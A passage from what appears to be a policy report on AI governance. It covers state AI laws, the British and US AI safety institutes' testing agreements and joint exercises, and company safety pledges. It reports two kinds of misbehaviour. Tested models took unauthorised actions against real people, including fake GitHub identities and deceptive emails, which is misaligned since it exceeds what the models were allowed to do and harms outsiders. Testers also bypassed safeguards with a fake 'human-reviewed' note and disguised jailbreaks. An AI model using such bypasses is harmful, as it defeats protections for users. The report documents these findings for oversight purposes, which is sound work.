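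Four states are weak evidence of a national effect, and most bills fail in any year. In Virginia, Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed a broad AI bill in March 2025, nine months before the order. Showing that the order stopped a bill would require evidence that the bill would otherwise have passed, such as a sponsor who had enough votes but gave up because of the broadband money. New Mexico is better evidence of what officials believed, because its broadband office acted on the threat before any bill had become law.

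### What the legislatures passed

The best count of enacted state AI laws comes from New York University's Center on Technology Policy. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, by the center's director (Brennen, 2026), compares the laws enacted by 1 July with those enacted by the same date a year earlier.

| Enacted by 1 July | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws | 121 | 109 |
| States with at least one new AI law | 39 | 29 |
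| New AI laws per state that passed any | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Data centre laws | 27 | 28 |

The number of laws fell by 10%, but the number of states passing them fell by 26%, so the states that did legislate passed more laws on average. If the threat had an effect, it probably kept some states from passing any AI law and did little to restrain the rest.

Legislative calendars explain part of the drop. The legislatures of Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so they met in 2025 but not in 2026. All four passed AI laws in 2025, so they probably account for four of the ten states that dropped out. Ten of the 21 states without a new AI law were also still in session on 1 July. In 2025, the number of states with new AI laws rose from 39 to 46 between July and December.

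Bullock cites a prediction that the threat would work best on small conservative states, which need the broadband money, while rich progressive states could do without it. The count gives this little support. By July 2026, 61% of the states where Republicans held the governorship and both legislative chambers had passed an AI law, compared with 69% of those where Democrats did. The gap is small, and without the same percentages for 2025 it is impossible to tell whether the order widened it.

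### Following the money

If legislators feared for their broadband money, states with more of it should have been less willing to pass AI laws. Consistent with this, Brennen found that BEAD allocations averaged $742.2 million in the 29 states with new AI laws and $920.9 million in the 21 without. He then recalculated the averages with California counted among the states with new laws, because it had not yet passed an AI law in 2026 but was widely expected to.

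The article gives the new averages as $873.7 million for states with laws and $779.6 million for states without, which would reverse the pattern, but it appears to have swapped the two labels. Moving California's $1,864 million from one group to the other gives this result, in millions of dollars.

| | States with a 2026 AI law | States without |
|---|---|---|
| Total before | 29 × 742.2 = 21,524 | 21 × 920.9 = 19,339 |
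| Total after California moves | 21,524 + 1,864 = 23,388 | 19,339 − 1,864 = 17,475 |
| New average | 23,388 ÷ 30 = **779.6** | 17,475 ÷ 20 = **873.7** |

If the printed labels were correct, California's allocation would have to be $4,687 million to produce the first average and $3,747 million to produce the second. These figures conflict, and each is at least twice the true allocation.

The corrected averages still fit the prediction, since states without new laws have $94 million more at stake. But Texas has by far the largest allocation, at $3.3 billion, and its legislature did not hold a regular session in 2026. Excluding all four states without a regular session lowers the average for states without laws to about $810 million, only about $30 million above the other group. The averages also use each state's whole allocation, whereas the order puts only the non-deployment part at risk.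 Brennen concludes that no simple pattern connects the money to the states that held back, and his conclusion still holds after the correction.

### Fewer laws and a common rule

The order may have influenced which AI issues states chose to legislate on. The federal legislation it proposes would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI. These exceptions do not apply to the funding condition, but legislators could reasonably take them as a sign of which laws the White House would tolerate. The White House has also said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

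In 2025 only California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners. By July 2026 another 14 states had done so, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. States also passed at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI. Over the same period, Brennen saw a "near total collapse" of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, the kind the order attacks by name. He thinks child safety and data centres would probably have attracted attention anyway. Lawsuits and news reports about chatbots and teenagers had given legislators of both parties a strong reason to act.

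The order's stated aim is to replace "50 discordant" state regimes with a single national standard. States that pass no AI law do have identical rules in one sense, and Holzinger and Knill's measure would show no variation among them. But companies in those states have no common standard to follow, so their conduct can vary as much as before. The December order gives states no text to adopt, whereas under the highway law legislatures knew that a drinking age of 21 would protect their money, and all 50 ended up with that age.

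The patchwork of state AI laws that Trump criticized in the order has grown since he signed it. States have enacted 109 new AI laws in 2026, adding to the 159 they enacted in 2025, and a state that passes none in 2026 keeps its earlier ones. On 1 December the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, described state AI regulation as expanding in 2026 (Jones 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

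Congress could set a common rule by statute, and the White House has urged it to. But a bipartisan House draft drew strong criticism from both parties in June.

States have come closest to a shared rule on companion chatbots, without federal money or a federal text. Most of the 14 new laws build on those of California and New York. They require operators to warn users that a chatbot is not human and to address risks such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors. They differ more on age checks and parental supervision, where Republican-backed bills are more likely to set stricter requirements.

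## AI safety institutes and their testing agreements

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models. It usually has no power to regulate developers and no grants to withhold from them, so it has to ask their permission to examine a model before release. The British and American institutes have tested models from leading companies on this basis since 2024. Companies have fixed weaknesses that the testers found, but there appears to be no published case in which either institute's tests stopped a release.

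### What the institutes can and cannot do

The British government set up a taskforce on frontier models in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when it hosted the Bletchley summit on AI safety. In February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, rather than bias or free speech. The institute can hire researchers, write tests, publish results and advise ministers, but it cannot order a company to hand over a model, fine one that refuses or block a release. It describes itself as a secondary check and leaves release decisions to developers.

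The US Department of Commerce announced its own AI Safety Institute the same month and placed it within NIST, which has no regulatory power either. The American institute's budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026). Both institutes compete with the companies they test for the same small group of researchers, and the companies can pay far more.

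### Why companies cooperate

Much of the most dangerous information about weapons is classified, so a developer may be unable to judge whether its model's advice on a nerve agent would work. A government institute whose staff have security clearances can make that judgment, and it does not charge the developer. The motives that Gutierrez identified also apply, since a company that cooperates looks responsible and may hope to avoid legislation.

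These motives did not produce quick results. Politico reported in April 2024, almost six months after the Bletchley summit, that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute anything close to access before release. Even Google DeepMind did not do so consistently, and told Time in 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it to the public.

Companies have had more reason to cooperate since models became skilled at hacking. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help, and shared it with 50 organisations so that they could repair their software. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article in an AI newsletter, reports that the White House opposed the company's plan to add another 70, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing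 power to serve everyone. Anthropic had not said whether it would challenge the administration's authority to object. A developer that watched this dispute, or the later one over Anthropic's military contracts, might think it risky to decline a voluntary test even though there is no penalty for doing so.

Some companies now want testing to be compulsory. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft had signed a voluntary testing agreement in May. A legal duty would also bind competitors that decline voluntary testing, which gives a cooperating company a commercial reason to support it.

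### What an agreement covers

The US institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Neither government appears to have published the full text of its agreements with developers, so outsiders know the terms mostly from announcements and from what the testers have done.

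The 2024 agreements provide for access to models both before and after release. With only a week before release, testers can run automated tests, but the company has little time to retrain the model if they find a serious problem. Testing an earlier version leaves more time for repairs, but that version may behave differently from the one customers eventually use.

Testers' access ranges from sending prompts and reading the answers, as any customer can, to working with a version of the model that has no safeguards. If a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, testers need a version that doesn't refuse to learn whether it could give a correct explanation. This matters because somebody may later find a way around the refusal. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given both institutes unprotected versions of its models, along with the scores from classifiers,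 which are separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content.

| | British institute | US agreements since 2024 | White House framework, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before or after release, as the company allows | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to "trusted partners" |
| Depth | Varies; some versions without safeguards | Varies; some versions without safeguards | Reportedly a near-final version in a secure environment |
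| Main subjects | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of human control, safeguards | Cyberattacks, weapons, safeguards | Hacking ability decides which models it covers |
| Publication | The institute publishes selected results | Halted since June 2026 | None; the benchmark is classified |
| Who decides on release | The company | The company | The company |

### One test from access to report

For example, Anthropic gave the British and American institutes access to an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for joint testing before releasing it on 22 October 2024. Each institute ran its own tests, and together they covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. They also tested released models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, to see how much the new one added to what anybody could already use.

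The cyberattack tests asked the models to break into deliberately vulnerable systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text, so a success is unambiguous.

| Tester | Tasks | New Claude model | Best existing model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| US institute | 40 public challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| British institute | Challenges at the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity | 36% | 29% |

The new model solved 13 challenges in the American test, one fewer than the model it was compared with, a gap that could easily be chance. It came out ahead in the British test, which used different tasks, many of them written by the British institute. The two halves of the report therefore give different impressions of whether the model was an advance in hacking.

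The results on safeguards were clearer. American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its restrictions, and the model usually gave answers that its built-in safeguards should have prevented. British testers also got past the safeguards, as researchers had with other companies' models.

The institutes published their report on 19 November, four weeks after Anthropic had released the model. They called the findings preliminary and gave no verdict on whether the model was safe. The agreement provided for feedback to the company, but the report does not list any changes Anthropic made in response. It contains a good deal of information about the model but gives outsiders almost no way to tell whether the test influenced the release.

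### From safety institute to CAISSI

The Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with censorship and regulation imposed under the guise of national security. The center's mandate narrowed to emphasize demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but expanded to include assessing foreign AI systems and arguing against what the administration considers burdensome regulation abroad. The center kept its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and continued testing.

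In 2026 the center lost much of its independence. According to the Associated Press, the Commerce Department hired a new director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also serves as acting director. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the president's new executive order. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about the halt (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). By November the center had not resumed publishing.

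By October the center was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center.

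On 8 November the Associated Press reported, citing two anonymous former government officials, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others argued that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but more money would not help outsiders who want to read the results. An informal reporting line also makes it harder for Congress to establish who gave an instruction.

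### The June 2026 order

Executive Order 14409 gives the main decisions on new models to security agencies and leaves the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, a consulting role. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". The order does not mention biological or chemical weapons, which both institutes test for.

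The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is likely to be covered. The government can preview a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners get access before the public so that, for example, a bank or an electricity company can repair its software before criminals have an equally capable model.

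The draft order that Trump declined to sign in May allowed a preview of up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed version is closer to what those officials wanted.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside would catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors between the developers and the agencies. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. The extra step would take up some of an already short 30-day window. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners,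 because no such criteria exist.

### A framework nobody outside can read

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials went through the final version with a larger group of companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the same day that the officials had decided not to release it to anybody outside the process.

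The framework's contents are known through people familiar with the briefing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that it covers closed models, which outsiders cannot download, if they are state of the art and pose national security risks. One source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. The government wants to review models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, it would hold them in high-security environments and log all access, and even the developer's own employees might have limited use of them.

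The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Strong Chinese open-weight models, from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, therefore escape review, although they are among the models that most worry US officials. American companies that publish open models also avoid the burden of review, but some fear that customers will prefer rivals' products because the government has examined them.

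Critics disagree about what is wrong with the arrangement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, calls it a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, argues that a rulebook known only to the companies cannot protect the public. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the web page for a lawsuit that the advocacy group filed on 1 September, alleges that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release their products. The order forbids mandatory licensing, and no report describes a company having a release blocked after declining a review. But because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot check what happens to a company that declines.

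Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported on 9 September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked for the text of the White House framework for testing AI models. A day later, CBS News confirmed in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration had still not released it. In its lawsuit, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of documents, including the framework and the legal authority for it. On 30 October the government refused to hand over any of them, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The White House does not appear to have published the text by early December.

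Although the government refused to release the documents, it had to supply an index describing each one, which revealed a few facts. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index.

| Withheld records | Pages | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 |
| Draft of the executive order, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 |
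| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners cleared for early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 |

The first of the 28 messages predates the framework by five weeks, so officials were clearing partners for access to unreleased models before they had finished writing the rules. The document is secret but there is some evidence of practice, whereas in most of the earlier cases the documents are public and the practice is uncertain. The index does not show how many models or companies were involved, or whether any developer changed its plans.

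One ground for withholding the framework is an exemption for classified information. In August a White House official had defended keeping the text private by saying that the government need not broadcast everything that is unclassified, which suggests that the text was not classified then. No court appears to have ruled on the exemptions.

### Three joint exercises

The two institutes belong to an international network of ten members, which governments agreed to create at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The others are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. In late 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". It has published three joint testing exercises, which are the best evidence of whether the institutes' methods are becoming more alike.

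The first joint test, in November 2024, was a pilot run by the American, British and Singaporean institutes on Llama 3.1, a model that Meta had already released. The main aim was to learn why teams running the same test can get different scores, and small choices of method turned out to matter. For example, if a model had a 20% chance of solving a hacking task at each attempt, an institute that allowed one attempt would report a success rate of about 20%. An institute that allowed five attempts and counted any success would report about 67%, since the chance of failing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Both figures would be correct, but a government that compared them without knowing how many attempts each institute allowed would think they came from two very different models.

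The second exercise, in February 2025, tested safeguards in ten languages and also covered cybersecurity. The third, that July, tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In both exercises, testers used another AI model for much of the work of judging whether thousands of responses were harmful. In the third, this automated judge was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

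A judge whose error rate varies by language can distort or even reverse a comparison between languages. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 20% of the time in both English and Kiswahili, and the judge misses 10% of them in English but 30% in Kiswahili. The reported rates would be 18% and 14%, so the model would wrongly look safer in Kiswahili. Institutes that all used this judge would get similar results, but they would share the same errors in the same languages.

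In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded each member's documented role in each exercise. This gave 29 records because ten members took part in each of the first two exercises and nine in the third, which the United States did not join. The third exercise took place in July 2025, the month after the Trump administration renamed the US institute, but the timing does not prove a connection.

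In every exercise, the leading institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the multilingual test, Singapore ran everything on its own platform and wrote the guide that other members used to label answers. Kenya labelled and analysed the Kiswahili responses. In the third exercise, Kenya also wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the leading institute ran them, and tools built by others scored the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office did run their own tests.

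Canada's role was close to Kenya's, so national wealth does not explain the division. Canada translated, labelled and analysed the Cantonese and Farsi material, and no document shows that it ran a model in any exercise. Adan and colleagues cannot tell from the records whether either country chose this role. They argue that contributing to a test does not by itself enable a country to repeat it independently, because that also requires computing power, access to the models and control over the method.

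Their analysis also suggests that the exercises are limited evidence of convergence, since the members used common methods partly because the leading institutes supplied the tools. Establishing that the institutes now test in the same way would require seeing each one apply the shared methods in its own tests of unreleased models, which are rarely public. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise after July 2025, and since then the two best-known members have diverged in how much they publish. In December 2026 the British institute announced that two OpenAI models had completed a simulated attack on the network of a company with sensitive research, according to AFP's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). By then, CAISI had published no findings of its own for five months.

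### What the tests have changed

The best-documented effects come from two accounts that companies published in September 2025. Anthropic described how the two institutes attacked the classifiers that screen conversations with its models. Among other things, the testers found that a false note claiming a human had already reviewed the conversation could get dangerous content past the classifiers. They also built a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many different harmful requests, by disguising the text so that the classifiers did not recognise it. Anthropic fixed the first weakness and redesigned the system to address the second, because a patch for one disguise would have left others available.

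OpenAI reported that the US center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf. An attacker could have combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to take control of a user's session, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent the company more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, and some led to engineering changes.

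Both companies chose what to disclose and had an interest in appearing responsive, so these accounts are a form of self-attestation. They are still better evidence than most in the earlier cases because they link a particular finding to a particular fix. It is hard to judge whether the companies would have found the same weaknesses themselves. They employ their own testers and hire outside ones, but the flaws were still there when the institutes tested. The evidence that testing affects releases is much weaker. The 2024 Claude test did not visibly delay any release, although the testers defeated the model's safeguards. The clearest case of a government trying to limit a model's distribution is the White House's objection to the wider Mythos preview, but that objection did not come from a test by the institute's successor.

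Testing can also put outsiders at risk. In July 2026 the British institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off important safeguards during cybersecurity tests. According to Nolan's article, the two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. The institute learned something important about how the models behave, disclosed the episode, and began building network controls and live monitoring.

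Because the institutes depend on companies, they could be reluctant to publish bad news. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier research suggesting that evaluators who rely on industry for their tools feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them future access, even when nobody threatens them. The British government has another reason to be tactful. It signed partnerships with Anthropic in February 2025, on the day it renamed the institute, and with OpenAI that July, partly in the hope of economic growth. There is little direct evidence that the institute has softened its conclusions, and its published findings include several that embarrassed both companies. But a softened report would look much like an honest report on a safer model, so the public record cannot show whether any softening has occurred.

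The documented interference so far has come from government. Trump administration officials ordered a halt to publication of the American reports, while OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The mandatory testing that Microsoft proposes would end the dependence on companies' goodwill, but it would not by itself protect the testers from the politicians they work for.

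## Company pledges made to governments

Testing agreements cover one developer at a time, and outsiders rarely see the terms. Governments have also brought many AI companies together to make public promises. The White House did this in 2023 and September 2026, Britain and South Korea at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and France in November 2026. The pledges have led companies to publish documents that they probably would not have written otherwise, and California has since made one kind of document compulsory. There is much less evidence that the pledges changed how companies build or release their models.

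### How a government convenes companies

The host government decides whom to invite and when. Its officials negotiate a text with the guests, who then sign it in public. Some hosts also set a deadline for the signers to act.

Governments can get companies to act by inviting them to a summit, even before anyone signs a pledge. Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies ahead of the AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. The big American developers published theirs shortly before the summit began. Executives who were about to meet the prime minister had an obvious reason to publish something first.

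Negotiation usually softens the text. The host government wants a long list of signatures, so a company can get a sentence changed by hinting that it might stay away. The eight commitments companies made in Seoul include the phrase "as appropriate" four times. Companies also find it easiest to promise what they already do, so a pledge may describe the industry's conduct without changing it.

| Pledge | Companies | Follow-up date | Who checks |
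|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 15, plus Apple in 2024 | None | Nobody |
| G7 code of conduct, 2023 | No signatures; about 20 organisations reported in 2025 | Voluntary reports from 2025 | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16, later 20 | A safety framework by the February 2025 summit in Paris | Nobody official |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, added later | An auditor that each company hires |
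| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10 at first | None | Outside evaluators, "where appropriate" |

### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the three-page document until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House set up no way to check whether they did.

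Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to determine whether all 16 companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. For each indicator, a company earned a point if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes.

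| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack their own models to find dangers, with outside help (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Make AI-generated audio and images identifiable | 4 | 92% |
| Report models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
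| Research AI's risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Use AI on major problems such as disease and climate change | 3 | 35% |

Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13%), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero out of three for protecting their weights. The paper's 17% average for this measure counts Palantir among the eleven, but its table of detailed scores gives Palantir all three points. That would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

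The score for identifying AI-generated content is misleadingly high because half of the signers make no audio or image models and received full marks for having nothing to label. Leaving out those 32 points would lower the overall average from 53% to 50%.

Vague wording also made the scoring difficult. Two researchers separately judged each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team discussed the rest. On the indicator for protecting children, Meta earned the point by working with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

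### What the scores cannot show

A company that acted but published nothing about it scored zero, though only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A lack of disclosure is the weakest evidence of inaction on the security of model weights, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help someone steal them. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that each of the three indicators for weight security was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without harm.

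Scores can also be too generous because they rest on companies' own statements, though the researchers rejected some of these. Salesforce, for example, earned no point for its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

The scores are even weaker evidence of what the companies would have done without the pledge. They describe conduct at one date, with no earlier scores and none for companies that did not sign. The team's automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so it could pick up measures that came before the first signatures in July. OpenAI, for example, had already brought in outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which any company selling a model would do without a pledge.

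The first seven signers averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September. More than 15 months had passed since either group signed, so the first group's extra two months are unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already closer to the first group's business practices. The invented hiring code had the same problem, since its signers were more careful from the start.

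The pledge's most plausible real effect is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The signers had promised to set up or join a body for sharing safety standards, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum within a week of signing. Amazon and Meta joined later, and the six members are also the six highest scorers. But companies do not usually design an association in a week, so the founders must have been planning it while they negotiated the pledge. The White House may have encouraged the plan or simply written it into the pledge.

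### A deadline in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which had a deadline. In its press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK government stressed that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had joined and that signers would not deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

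Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (full text in AGORA, 2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. In it, the company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, such as a model that gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. It also explains how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model crosses one. The text restates all eight subjects of the White House commitments, so companies such as Naver of South Korea accepted them without having signed in Washington.

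Sixteen companies pledged at the Seoul summit to publish AI safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published frameworks by March 2025, including ten from the original 16 signers (METR, 2025). Three of the 12 had little to do with the pledge, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023 and Google DeepMind released its own a few days before the summit.

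The other nine are good evidence that the deadline worked. Seven of them, from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI, came out in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. It is hard to think of another reason for companies in three countries to publish the same kind of document in the same month. xAI's was only a draft, which it later replaced.

Companies that missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework faced no penalty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in a version from March 2025, names six signers without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It also lists IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. A copy of METR's list from December 2025 has the same eight names, so it records no late publication in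 nine months. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed the companies that had agreed to the commitments, with names added on 7 February 2025, but the list of companies that had delivered came from METR, a non-profit.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would reach 51%.

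The scores measure companies against a framework that SaferAI, the researchers' own organisation, had helped to develop. No company had promised to meet it, so a low score does not mean that a company broke its Seoul pledge. The researchers also judged only what companies wrote down. The scores are more telling where the documents lack something the Seoul text did ask for. Signers had promised thresholds clear enough to tell whether a model had crossed them, but every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity.

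Most of the frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider," which leave companies free to decide later even on steps as serious as pausing development. Several measure risk relative to competitors. If each company accepts any risk that a rival's model already poses, one careless release can lower the standard for everyone.

Companies have revised these documents often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Revision is reasonable in a young field, and the Seoul text allows it if companies publicly explain their reasons. But Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened without clear justification. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has let the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. Anthropic's February 2026 version made its promise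 to hold back a dangerous model depend partly on what competitors do. Both changes weaken the firmest promise in the Seoul text, which was to stop in the extreme case regardless of what others did.

### The G7 code and its reports

The G7 group of large democracies published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Its 11 commitments cover subjects such as managing risk and protecting data. Companies signed the White House text, but the G7 code has a reporting scheme instead of signatures. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a research and policy body for mostly wealthy countries, opened the scheme in February 2025. Any organisation can fill in a questionnaire about how it applies the code, and the OECD publishes the answers.

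About 20 organisations reported in the first round that spring, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a large group of Japanese companies. So many Japanese companies probably took part because Japan had led the G7 talks that produced the code.

Because every company answers the same questions, the reports are easier to compare than the safety reports on automated vehicles, for which each company chose its own format. But companies answer in prose and nobody verifies the answers. If two reports both describe red-teaming, a reader can't tell whether one company spent a weekend on it and the other spent six months. The reports are a useful catalogue of the methods companies are willing to describe, but weak evidence of how thoroughly companies use them.

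### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed cases in which their models reached outside systems during testing. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in 2023, did not sign the accord.

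The six agreed that companies developing frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
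- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

Large banks organise their risk control in a similar way. The accord targets a real weakness, since Stelling and colleagues had found that the typical company framework trailed the best one by the widest margin in governance. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a post resembling a chief risk officer.

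The accord carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with wrongdoers. He did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which Marchant had suggested could treat a broken public promise as deception.

The original text had no dates. The president's AI task force and the companies agreed on some when they met on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets them out. The White House lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

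| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene a board committee that reviews compliance | 31 January 2027 |

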